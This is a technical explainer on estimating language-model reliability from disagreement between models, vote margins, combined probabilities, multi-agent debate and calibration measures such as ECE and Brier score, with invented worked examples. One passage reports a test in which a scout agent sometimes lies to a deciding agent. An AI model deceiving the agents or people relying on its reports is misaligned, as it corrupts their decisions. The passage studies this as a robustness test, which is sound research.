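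The simplest cross-model signal, asking the second model the question and checking whether its answer differs, beat surprise on all four tests. It takes more computation because the second model has to write an answer. Its lead on GSM8K is partly due to how good some of the second models were. In one pair, the second model got 90% of the problems right and the first got 37%, so the system should have just returned the second model's answer. In two GSM8K pairs where the models' accuracies were about 7 points apart, comparing answers scored 0.92 and 0.82, against 0.88 and 0.83 for semantic entropy. An evaluator should therefore report each model's accuracy alongside any disagreement score, because a much stronger second model can make disagreement look more useful than it would be among models of similar accuracy.

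Surprise may work better on long answers if the average leaves out routine tokens. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) averages a similar measure over only the 100 highest-scoring tokens in each solution. This average predicted failures slightly better than the first model's own entropy, with an AUROC of 0.851 against 0.817 on GSM8K and 0.773 against 0.718 on MATH-500.

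### Comparing predicted probabilities

Yes-or-no questions make disagreement easier to measure, because each model's view reduces to one number. MUSE, a method from Kruse, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Yet Effective*, asks each model the same question ten times and treats the share of "yes" answers as its probability. It then measures how far apart the probabilities are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probabilities p and q, this is

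JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no forecast. The panel's disagreement is the average divergence between each model's probability and the panel's mean.

Suppose one model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%. The mean is 50%, and each model's divergence from it is 0.10, so the disagreement is 0.10. If both models had given it 50%, the mean would be the same but the disagreement would be zero. A system that reported only the mean would not distinguish two models that contradict each other from two that are both uncertain.

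MUSE selects which predictions to average based on their disagreement. It starts with the most confident prediction, adds the others in order of confidence, and stops when the next one would increase disagreement by more than a set tolerance. A conservative version continues only while each addition reduces the sum of disagreement and average entropy. Both versions first collect a minimum number of predictions, which can include several samples from the same model. The method needs only text, but someone has to choose the tolerance and the minimum.

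This selection could go wrong when the most confident model is mistaken, because later predictions have to be consistent with that model's. It also removes some of the disagreement, so an evaluator should measure it across the whole panel before any selection.

Kruse and colleagues tested MUSE on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Here AUROC measures how well the probability of "yes" separates true cases from false ones, so the figures aren't comparable with those above. On TruthfulQA, MUSE's conservative version scored 0.72 with the two best models but only 0.51 with all four. One of the other two, Mistral-7B, scored 0.29 alone because it tended to give false cases a higher probability of "yes" than true ones. The best single model, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen, scored 0.73 when Kruse and colleagues took its probabilities from the text "Answer is Yes" or "Answer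 is No".

The MUSE paper argues that the method's advantage is better calibration. With the two best models, MUSE's probabilities were off by an average of 38 points, compared with 57 for the single model. But when the single model's probabilities were measured from repeated answers, the error was only 19 points, although its AUROC fell to 0.63.

The results on hospital records were also mixed. MUSE predicted stays of three days or more slightly better than the best single model (0.61 against 0.58), but a single model was best at predicting deaths (0.68 against 0.63). When Kruse and colleagues used the sum of disagreement and entropy directly as a score, that score had an AUROC of between 0.50 and 0.53 on three hospital tasks. So MUSE may help choose which predictions to combine, but there is little evidence that its uncertainty score identifies errors.

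### Reading what the disagreement is about

A three-to-two vote looks the same whether the minority has found a flaw in the majority's argument or has misread the question. In *DISCOUQ*, Jiang (2026) tries to tell these cases apart by having a model read the arguments.

Five agents answer each question and explain their reasoning. If they disagree, another call to the model rates how much evidence the two sides share, whether the minority adds new information, how strong its argument is, how certain the majority sounds, how complex the reasoning is, and at what stage the two sides diverge. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to answers already marked right or wrong, converts the vote and the ratings into a probability that the majority is right.

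All five agents are the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, with different instructions, such as to act as a devil's advocate or to check each step. The method is therefore closer to self-consistency with varied prompts than to a comparison of different models, and a false belief from training can affect all five agents. When they are unanimous, the method fills in default ratings, so it has almost no information to use.

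On 2,750 questions from four tests, reading the arguments averaged an AUROC of 0.802, compared with 0.770 for the vote count and 0.791 for a single call in which a model read all five responses and stated its confidence. The gain is small, and the method needs answers already marked right or wrong and an extra call for every split. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it did worse than the vote count (0.766 against 0.796). The agents got 96% of those questions right, which left few errors for the formula to learn from.

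Jiang also replaced two of the five Qwen agents with Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, this raised the AUROC of the plain vote count from 0.798 to 0.881, above the 0.867 from reading the original team's arguments. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, it rose from 0.647 to 0.675, still below the 0.706 from reading the arguments. The mixed team split less often on both tests, but each split was better evidence of an error. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and changing the team also changed some of the majority answers. Still, the results suggest that an evaluator with a panel of copies of one model should try adding a different model before building anything more elaborate.

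### When disagreement predicts error

Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement was more useful on tasks where the models had similar strengths. Across tasks, the AUROC of added uncertainty had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap between the sets of questions that the models got right. It had a correlation of −0.72 with how many more questions the panel could get right than its best model if someone always picked the right answer.

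A small example shows why. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right, and they never give the same wrong answer.

| Questions (invented data) | Same strengths | Different strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 60 |
| Only the first model right | 0 | 20 |
| Only the second model right | 0 | 20 |
| Neither right | 20 | 0 |
| Total disagreements | 20 | 40 |
| First model wrong when they disagree | 100% | 50% |

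If both models can answer the same questions correctly, they agree on those questions and give different answers to the rest, so the first model is wrong whenever they disagree. If the models have different strengths, half of the disagreements are false alarms, in which the first model is right and the second is wrong.

But the panel with different strengths can be more useful to someone who can recognise the right answer. When its models disagree, one of them is always right, so it should show the user both answers. When the other panel's models disagree, all their answers are wrong, so that panel should abstain. AUROC does not capture this difference, so an evaluator should also count how often the conflicting answers include a right one.

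The correlations come from only about ten tasks, which also differ in other ways, such as how many valid answers a question has. For example, two models can summarise an article quite differently without either being wrong. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, added uncertainty had an AUROC of only 0.53.

*Doc2CI* (2026) found a similar problem with configuration files for software testing. Of 86 cases in which the models' scores were far apart, only 18 involved broken output, and at most 37% were genuine failures even under a strict count. In one case, two models expressed the instruction "Use Ubuntu 22.04" with different settings, and both were correct. Disagreement can still be a good reason to look again. In a test described by *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a second model added to save money disagreed with the first, which exposed a faulty translation that the existing checks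 had accepted.

Differences in wording cause false alarms even when there is only one right answer. Gorbett and Jana warn that their surprise score can penalise a correct answer because the second model would have phrased it differently. Results from the method that compares meanings depend heavily on how the evaluator measures similarity. Hamidieh and colleagues mainly used a general measure of text similarity, but on TriviaQA they also tried a model that judges whether one answer implies the other. Using that model raised the AUROC of total uncertainty for all five models, by up to 0.07. The AUROC of within-model uncertainty rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for three, by at most 0.022. The likely reason is that a model tends to repeat its own phrasing, whereas different models phrase the same answer differently.

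In the invented data, the system is wrong on 43% of its 300 splits. If the comparison step wrongly counted differences in wording as splits on 10% of the 700 unanimous questions, it would add 70 false splits, and the system would be wrong on only about 36% of the resulting 370. Missing a real disagreement is more dangerous. A general similarity measure might rate "5 mg twice a day" and "50 mg twice a day" as nearly identical, and the system would then report that the models agree on the dose. Evaluators should have people label a sample of answer pairs from different models, including many with numbers, dates and negations, and report how often the comparison step makes each kind of mistake.

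A weak model in the panel can also do harm, as Mistral's effect on MUSE suggests. In the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues, Llama was the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, answering 69% of questions correctly. Comparing its answers with those of the other models lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626, probably because the weaker models often disagreed with its correct answers. The same comparison slightly raised the AUROC of Mistral, which answered only 35% correctly. Weighting the models equally makes sense only if they are about equally accurate, so an evaluator should repeat the test leaving out one model at a time.

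Weaker models can sometimes help check a stronger one. On TriviaQA, a panel of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters improved the score for a Qwen model with 32 billion. The system also should not simply side with the better model. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Flash with GPT-5.4 on factual questions where exactly one of them was right. Gemini was right more often on every dataset, but GPT-5.4 was right on a sizeable share of the questions.

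Disagreement between models cannot expose an error that they all make. Choosing models from different families may not help much, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026).

### Evidence from newer models

Experiments on these methods mostly used open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The main exceptions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well behind the best systems. Larger models may also be harder to check. When Hamidieh and colleagues increased the size of the model under test on TriviaQA, both within-model and total uncertainty tended to become less useful, although total uncertainty remained the more useful of the two.

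Two newer tests support the basic idea on other kinds of tasks. *FORUM* (2026) used a pool of eight models to find the object in a picture that matches a description. In one combination of models, answers that no other model supported were right 31% of the time, compared with 60% when two models agreed and 85% when three did. When a model answered consistently but the others contradicted it, it was right only a third of the time.

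*Wrong Together* (2026) had six models simulate people's survey answers, then tested which signals could identify invalid estimates of the differences between results. Cross-model disagreement had an AUROC of 0.87. For five of the six models, variation in a model's own answers scored only 0.51 to 0.58 at identifying that model's invalid estimates. But pooling that variation across all six models gave a score of 0.88 for the panel's estimates. Evaluators who already have repeated answers from each model should therefore test the pooled variation as well, since it requires no extra calls and no judgement about whether two models' answers mean the same thing.

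## Combining the models' answers into one confidence

Most disagreement scores only rank answers from least to most doubtful. If two models out of three answer "Canberra", the system still needs a way to calculate whether the confidence shown to the user should be 60%, 80% or 98%. Probability theory gives an exact figure for an idealised panel of models. The right figure for a real panel is often lower, by an amount that depends on which of the ideal conditions fail.

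### What a lead in the vote is worth

Suppose several models choose between two answers, such as "yes" and "no". Each has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and whether one model is right gives no information about whether the others are. Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, shows that under these conditions a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and that its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. If each model is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three models, 84% with five and 94% with thirteen.

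Those figures are averages over many questions. On a single question, the vote count is further evidence. Suppose h models vote for an answer and k vote against it. If the answer is right, the probability of those particular votes is p^h(1 − p)^k. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − p)^h p^k. When both answers were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

P(answer is right) = p^h(1 − p)^k / [p^h(1 − p)^k + (1 − p)^h p^k].

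Dividing the top and bottom by p^h(1 − p)^k leaves

P(answer is right) = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^m),

where m = h − k is the lead. Each vote against cancels one vote for, so only the lead matters. At p = 0.7, a vote of 8 to 6 gives 84.5%, the same as a vote of 2 to 0.

| Accuracy of each model | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 84.5% | 92.7% |
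| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

A system should base its confidence in each answer on how the models voted on it. With 14 models that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall. A system that gave every answer 93.8% confidence would be calibrated, but it would be much too confident in an answer that won 8 to 6.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. According to the formula, the second verdict is more likely to be right, because its lead is 14 rather than 12. Few people would accept that, with good reason, since a thousand independent jurors who are each right 70% of the time would almost never divide so evenly. The close vote suggests that the case is unusually hard or that the assumptions are wrong. A close vote on a large panel of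 models suggests the same, but the formula doesn't account for this because it treats p as known.

### Why real panels fall short of the formula

For models that are right 80% of the time, the formula gives a confidence of 98.5% when all three agree and 80% when the vote is two to one. In the invented data, the models are right 79.8% of the time on average, but the system is right on 95% of the unanimous questions and 70% of the two-to-one questions. Its unanimous answers are therefore wrong 5% of the time, more than three times the 1.5% that the formula predicts.

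One reason could be that some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% of the time on the other half, and the models' errors are independent within each half. Their average accuracy is still 80%. The harder half accounts for nearly all of the unanimous errors and most of the splits. As a result, a unanimous answer is right 96.3% of the time and a two-against-one answer 70.2% of the time. These figures are close to the invented ones, even though no model influenced another.

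That calculation allows only two answers, but the invented questions have more, since the three models sometimes give three different answers. This should make agreement stronger evidence, because wrong models can choose different answers. If there are four options and wrong models choose at random among the three wrong ones, a two-against-one vote from models that are each right 80% of the time is right 91% of the time rather than 80%. The invented panel's 70% is well below that, which suggests that the models also tend to choose the same wrong answers.

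Models' answers can be correlated even if the models never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes become correlated through common causes, such as evidence that all the voters have seen. For language models, these causes include shared training text and search results. A later section covers how to measure the overlap in the models' errors.

The encyclopedia also describes a problem with grouping questions by these common causes. Within a narrow enough group, such as questions about one popular myth, the models' remaining errors may well be independent. But in some of those groups most models will be wrong, and a larger panel will then be wrong more often. With three models that are each right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 22% of the time. If 10% of all questions mislead most models in this way, the accuracy of an ever larger panel approaches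 90% rather than 100%, and on the misleading questions its confidence and error rate both grow.

Two other assumptions concern the answers themselves. The formula starts from even odds, but List shows that the result also depends on r, the probability of the answer before anyone votes:

P(answer is right) = r/(r + (1 − r)((1 − p)/p)^m).

Suppose 10% of contracts contain a certain illegal clause, and two models check a contract for it. Each model is right 80% of the time, whether or not the clause is there, and their errors are independent. If both report finding the clause, the probability that it is there is 64%. It would be 94% if half of all contracts contained the clause.

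The formula also assumes that each model is as good at recognising true claims as false ones. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 90% of true claims but "no" to only 60% of false ones. Its "no" is then much stronger evidence than its "yes". If one such model answers "yes" and another answers "no", the claim has a 27% chance of being true, although the vote is tied. Evaluators of yes-or-no systems should therefore measure accuracy separately for true and false claims.

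### Larger panels disagree more often

Even an ideal panel will often look divided. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie calculate how often a user would notice the division. They call a panel visibly divided when at least two advisers are on each side, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake.

If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, all 20 are right on 12% of questions, exactly 19 are right on another 27%, and at least two are wrong on the remaining 61%. Yet the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time. A user would therefore usually see two or more advisers contradict an answer that is almost certainly correct.

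As the panel grows, both a correct majority and visible division become nearly certain. Sasahara and colleagues ask which gets there faster. For a panel of K advisers, the chance of avoiding visible division shrinks roughly like p^K, since nearly everyone has to be right. A wrong majority is most likely to arise from a near tie. Each near tie has a probability of about (p(1 − p))^(K/2), and there are roughly 2^K ways for one to happen, so the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(p(1 − p)))^K. The two rates are equal when

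p = 2√(p(1 − p)), or p = 4(1 − p),

which gives p = 80%.

When advisers are at least 80% accurate, a correct majority is more likely than visible division, whatever the size of the panel. Below 80%, visible division becomes more likely once the panel is large enough. This first happens with 32 advisers at 75% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 6 at 60%.

A panel can still be reliable at the boundary. With 14 advisers who are each 70% accurate, the majority is right on 93.8% of questions and the panel is visibly divided on 95.3%. Both happen on 89% of questions. An evaluator also cannot apply the boundary to an average score. If advisers are 51% accurate on half the questions and 89% accurate on the other half, their average accuracy is 70%, but with 14 advisers a correct majority is still more likely than visible division.

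The calculation is more useful for estimating how much disagreement to expect. If the models on a panel disagree far less than independent models would on equally difficult questions, they may be making the same mistakes. Separate experiments are needed to find out how users react to a divided panel.

### Averaging probabilities

Models can also give probabilities instead of votes. Averaging them is the obvious way to combine them, but it can waste evidence. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two independent pieces of evidence would each raise its probability to 80%. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so each piece multiplies the odds by 4. Together they raise the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. The average of the two probabilities is only 80%, and it would still be 80% if ten more independent sources also gave 80%.

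The starting odds, or base rate, should enter the multiplication only once. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) include the base rate in the combined forecast in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. If a claim starts at 20%, a forecast of 80% raises the odds sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. Two independent forecasts of 80% then combine to 98.5%. If the claim starts at 80% instead, two forecasts of 80% add no new evidence, and the combined forecast is still 80%.

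The models' independence matters at least as much. When two models read the same news article and both give 80%, the second may add no information. If the claim started at even odds, the right combined figure could be anywhere from 80% to 94%, depending on how much independent information the second forecast adds, which can't be determined from the two forecasts alone.

Ranjan and Gneiting's *Combining probability forecasts* (2010) showed that if two or more forecasters are calibrated and their forecasts differ, any weighted average that uses more than one of them is uncalibrated and not extreme enough. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's pair of calibrated forecasters, whose average was too cautious at both ends, is an example.

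Ranjan and Gneiting propose adjusting the average afterwards. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives the formula in a general form. For a single yes-or-no claim it becomes

combined probability = B(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … ),

where the weights w add up to 1 and B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When both are 1, the average stays the same. When they are equal and above 1, the curve pushes the average away from 50%. With α = β = 2, for example, an average of x becomes 3x² − 2x³.

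| Average of the forecasts | After adjustment, α = β = 2 | After adjustment, α = β = 3 | Two independent pieces of evidence, each giving the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 94.1% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 98.8% |

α and β must be estimated from answers already marked right or wrong, because pushing confidence outward can make calibration worse. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that averaging calibrated forecasts can produce underconfidence, but that averaging overconfident ones can improve calibration. Language models are often overconfident, so the second case may be more common.

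Suppose each model in the invented system states 98% confidence in its own answer, and count each vote for a different answer as 2% confidence in the system's answer. When the models split two against one, the average is (98 + 98 + 2)/3 = 66%, close to the actual accuracy of 70%, while multiplying the odds gives 98%. When they all agree, the average is 98% and multiplying the odds gives more than 99.999%, but the actual accuracy is 95%. Averaging works better here because it tends to understate confidence, which partly cancels the models' overconfidence. With better calibrated models, the average would be too low.

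The adjustment can also move confidence toward 50%. With α = β = 0.5, it turns 99% into 94%. Even that reduction would have been far too small for the very overconfident panel in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*.

### Weighting the models by their reliability

A plain vote gives every model the same weight, which is wrong if some are much more accurate. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70% of the time, with independent errors and two possible answers. If both weaker models disagree with the stronger one, its answer has odds of 9 to 1 in favor from its own accuracy and (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, against from theirs. The stronger model's answer therefore has a 62% chance of being right, even though a plain vote would reject it.

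Taking the weights from the models' stated confidence lets them vary from question to question, but it can also let the least calibrated model decide the answer. A model that states 99% contributes odds of 99 to 1, enough to outweigh three models that each state 80% for a different answer, whose combined odds are 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4). It would outweigh them even if its answers at 99% were right only 80% of the time.

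*Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that when two models disagreed, their raw confidence scores often failed to show which one was right. The researchers tried calibrating the scores, which means converting them into better probabilities, but removing this step did not consistently reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Better calibrated scores therefore do not guarantee better answers, although the system may still need calibration to give the user an accurate probability.

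In *Uncertainty-Aware Answer Selection for Improved Reasoning in Multi-LLM Systems*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2025) have every model on the panel score every candidate answer, not just its own. An answer's score is the average log probability the models assign to its tokens. With three models and one answer from each, this takes nine scoring passes but doesn't require generating any new text. The system uses the scores only when the vote produces no clear majority.

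The tests used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On ARC, a set of science questions, choosing by score instead of at random raised accuracy from 83.9% to 89.0%. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it raised accuracy after a debate from 81.0% to 84.9%. Without debate, however, the three models together did worse on GSM8K than the best one alone. Three answers from each model gave 77.2%, even with the scoring, whereas nine answers from the best model gave 82.6%.

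The score that Agrawal and colleagues call calibrated is not a probability that the answer is right, so it is not calibrated in the sense used here. They call it calibrated because averaging puts answers from different models on a common scale. They also skip the score when the models agree, because they think all the models are very unlikely to make the same mistake. In the invented data, their method would therefore catch none of the 35 unanimous errors.

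For a small panel, measuring the accuracy of each voting pattern is more reliable. The invented system could replace its stated 98%, 90% and 60% with the observed 95%, 70% and 30%. This requires no assumption about independence or difficulty, because the marked answers already reflect both. An evaluator must then check the new figures on different questions, because they were calculated from the original 1,000 and will always match those. Panels with many models have too many patterns for this, so the evaluator might instead fit a curve that predicts accuracy from the size of the lead.

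### What discussion can add

The formulas above use answers that the models gave separately. Some systems instead let the models discuss the question, deliberately breaking the independence assumption so that the models can exchange facts and correct one another. Discussion is sometimes necessary because no single model has enough information.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of such cases. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job or properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 trials with each of its models and counted how often a majority voted for the better option.

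Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded in about 85% of trials. Groups of each other model succeeded in 17% to 36%, well below the 50% expected from tossing a coin. When one agent received all the facts and decided alone, it was right nearly every time, so the groups' failures came from not sharing the facts or not acting on them. Anthropic compares these failures to those of human groups, in which people discuss what everyone already knows and don't press a fact that only they know.

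Separate votes would not have solved this problem, because each agent began with evidence that favored the wrong answer. A large majority would only have reflected the facts the agents shared. When a system divides documents among its models, an evaluator should therefore run the same comparison with one model that reads all of them. If that model does much better, the system is losing information that no method of counting votes will recover.

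Telling agents to give dissenters more weight could cause a different failure, in which they believe a dissenter who is lying. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent made decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' route choices fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

### What discussion does to confidence

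On ordinary questions, where every model sees the same information, discussion often raises confidence without a matching gain in accuracy.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) recorded confidence throughout debates among open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters. Average confidence rose by 5.5 points to 93.1% in debates that ended with the right answer, and by 10.5 points to 89.3% in debates that ended with a wrong one. The gap therefore shrank from 8.7 points to 3.8, which made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Agents that switched answers also became more confident, by 7 to 11 points on average.

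Pitre and colleagues also found that discussion corrected a wrong initial majority about a third of the time and overturned a right one about 9% of the time. Agents that began in the minority with the right answer failed to change the result more than twice as often as they succeeded.

Even so, on five of the six sets of questions, the final answer was right more often than the initial majority answer. The exception was a set of ethical judgements, where accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. The exchange of arguments may not have caused the gains, because the models also had another chance to think. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, but letting agents retrieve evidence roughly halved them on two sets of questions that require several facts.

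Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of discussion from that of rethinking. They used teams of ten copies of one model with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, the copies revised their answers twice after reading each other's reasoning. In the other, they revised twice alone, using the same kind of prompt. The table gives the results on 100 difficult questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. The confidence gap is how much more confident the copies with right answers were than those with wrong answers.

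| Model | Team accuracy, alone and with discussion | Agreement with the most common answer, alone and with discussion | Confidence gap in points, alone and with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.7%, 60.7% | 81.7%, 90.1% | 4.2, 1.4 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 65.3%, 62.0% | 84.1%, 83.5% | 2.5, 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.7%, 45.0% | 64.0%, 79.6% | 3.1, 1.5 |

Discussion reduced the accuracy of all three teams, although the difference for Llama could be due to chance. It also shrank the confidence gap in all three, and did so on a set of mathematics problems as well. For Qwen and Llama, the vote became more lopsided while the answers got slightly worse, so anyone applying the vote-margin formula after the discussion would have been misled.

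Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the lost discrimination to conformity. But when the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, the confidence gap shrank about as much as it did with real discussion, to 0.7 points for Qwen, 0.9 for Ministral and 1.4 for Llama. Adding text to the prompt may therefore explain much of the loss. The increase in agreement is better evidence of conformity, because unrelated reasoning did not produce it.

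Confidence was a poor guide even before the discussion. Depending on the model, 79% to 96% of the first stated confidences were exactly 100. The models were small, and each team contained only copies of a single model, so the results may not apply to a mixed panel of current systems.

Longer discussion doesn't reliably help either. *Debate or Vote* models debate as a process in which another round leaves accuracy unchanged on average. Its measurements over five rounds with Qwen2.5-7B mostly fit this model. The agents' average accuracy stayed at 80% on medical questions and rose by one point on common-sense questions, but it fell steadily from 49% to 40% on formal logic.

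Training might make agents better at using one another's confidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a method in which agents state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and read each other's scores. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for accurate answers and calibrated scores.

### Scoring the answers before and after discussion

Discussion can make a system's confidence less accurate without changing any final answers. Suppose the three models in the invented system discuss the 200 two-against-one questions, and the dissenting model switches to the majority answer each time. The system now has 900 unanimous answers, of which 665 + 140 = 805 are right, or 89%. If it still gives every unanimous answer 98% confidence, its overconfidence on them grows from 3 percentage points to about 9. A system that kept a record of the first votes could give 95% confidence to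 the 700 answers that were unanimous before discussion and 70% to the other 200.

Shu's experiment, in which seven models became almost unanimous after one round of debate while their accuracy barely moved, shows that this is realistic.

To find out what the discussion contributed, an evaluator can work in this order:

1. Ask each model the question in a separate conversation, and save its answer and stated confidence.
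2. Combine these first answers with a rule fitted on other marked questions, and score the result.
3. Let the models discuss the question, save every round, and score the final response in the same way.
4. Have each model revise its own answer the same number of times without seeing the others, and score the result.

Each step needs accuracy, stated confidence and AUROC measured on the same questions. Comparing the third and fourth steps shows whether discussion did better than a second attempt. The saved answers show how often a correct answer was lost along the way. In one set of runs by Bertalanič and Fortuna, there were 100 mathematics problems that Ministral solved by revising alone but failed with discussion. In 96 of them, at least one of the ten copies had started the discussion with the right answer, and in 56, most of the copies had.

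If discussion improves the answers but makes confidence less informative, the system can return the answer reached after discussion, with a confidence based on both the first vote and the final result. The evaluator should separately measure the accuracy of answers that led two to one before the discussion and remained the final answer, and of answers that started in the minority and won. The second case will usually be rarer, so the test needs enough questions to estimate its accuracy.

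## Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs to know how confident the system was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Most benchmarks could supply both, but developers seldom publish calibration results. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) examined the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

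### Grouping answers by confidence

A single answer is either right or wrong, so calibration can only be measured over a group of answers. The usual procedure sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The invented system outputs only three confidence levels, so three bins are enough.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each group against its confidence. If a system is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. If it is overconfident, points fall below the diagonal. All three of the invented system's points are below the diagonal, and they get further from it as confidence falls. The diagram should also show the size of each group, because here the point furthest from the diagonal covers only 100 answers and the closest covers 700.

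Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_g/N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|,

where n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. It became a common measure in machine learning after Guo and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). The invented system's gaps are 3, 20 and 30 points, so its ECE is 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 30 = 9.1 percentage points.

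The system's mean confidence exceeds its accuracy by the same 9.1 points (92.6 − 83.5) because every group is overconfident. If some groups were underconfident, the gaps would partly cancel in the means but not in the ECE. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the ECE, which readers can calculate when a publication gives only the two averages.

Some publications report the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group (30 points here). Others square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. This root-mean-square error is √(0.7 × 3² + 0.2 × 20² + 0.1 × 30²), or 13.3 points. So the same system can have a calibration error of 9, 13 or 30 points, depending on the formula.

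### Rewarding honest probabilities

A system that reports 83.5% confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero on the invented questions, but its confidence would not help anyone tell which answers are wrong. To detect this problem, the evaluator needs a score that also rewards giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

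Brier score = (1/N) Σ (c − Y)²,

where c is the confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the system states c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The system can't change the second part, and the first is zero only when c = p. Reporting a confidence above or below p therefore makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

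The square is necessary because the plain distance |c − Y| would reward claiming certainty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty under the plain distance would be 0.42 at a stated confidence of 70% but only 0.30 at 100%.

| Voting pattern (invented data) | Penalty from right answers | Penalty from wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, 98% | 665 × 0.02² = 0.3 | 35 × 0.98² = 33.6 | 33.9 |
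| Two against one, 90% | 140 × 0.1² = 1.4 | 60 × 0.9² = 48.6 | 50.0 |
| All different, 60% | 30 × 0.4² = 4.8 | 70 × 0.6² = 25.2 | 30.0 |

The total is 113.9 over 1,000 questions, for a Brier score of 0.114.

Murphy showed in 1973 that this score has three parts. With a_g for a group's accuracy, c_g for its confidence and a for overall accuracy, they are

Brier score = Σ (n_g/N)(c_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g/N)(a_g − a)² + a(1 − a).

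The first part is miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy, and it reduces the score because a system that sorts easy questions from hard ones deserves credit. The third is the base uncertainty, which depends only on how often the system is right. (The split is exact only when all the answers in a group have the same confidence.)

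| Part of the Brier score (invented data) | Invented system | Always 83.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.018 | 0 |
| Minus resolution | 0.042 | 0 |
| Plus base uncertainty | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Brier score | 0.114 | 0.138 |

The invented system is badly calibrated and still beats the perfectly calibrated constant, because its three confidence levels carry real information.

The same split can show whether a poor score is worth repairing. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) compares ways of deciding which answers a program can accept without human review. A constant forecast would have had a Brier score of 0.16. Some of the methods separated right answers from wrong ones well but had poor Brier scores because of large calibration errors, which an engineer can correct afterwards.

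Brier scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so they can't rank models by calibration alone. *GLiDE* (2026) presents a model for making quick decisions. Its ECE was 2.0 points, the lowest among the ten highest-ranked models in the paper's comparison, but three models that were about one point more accurate had slightly better Brier scores.

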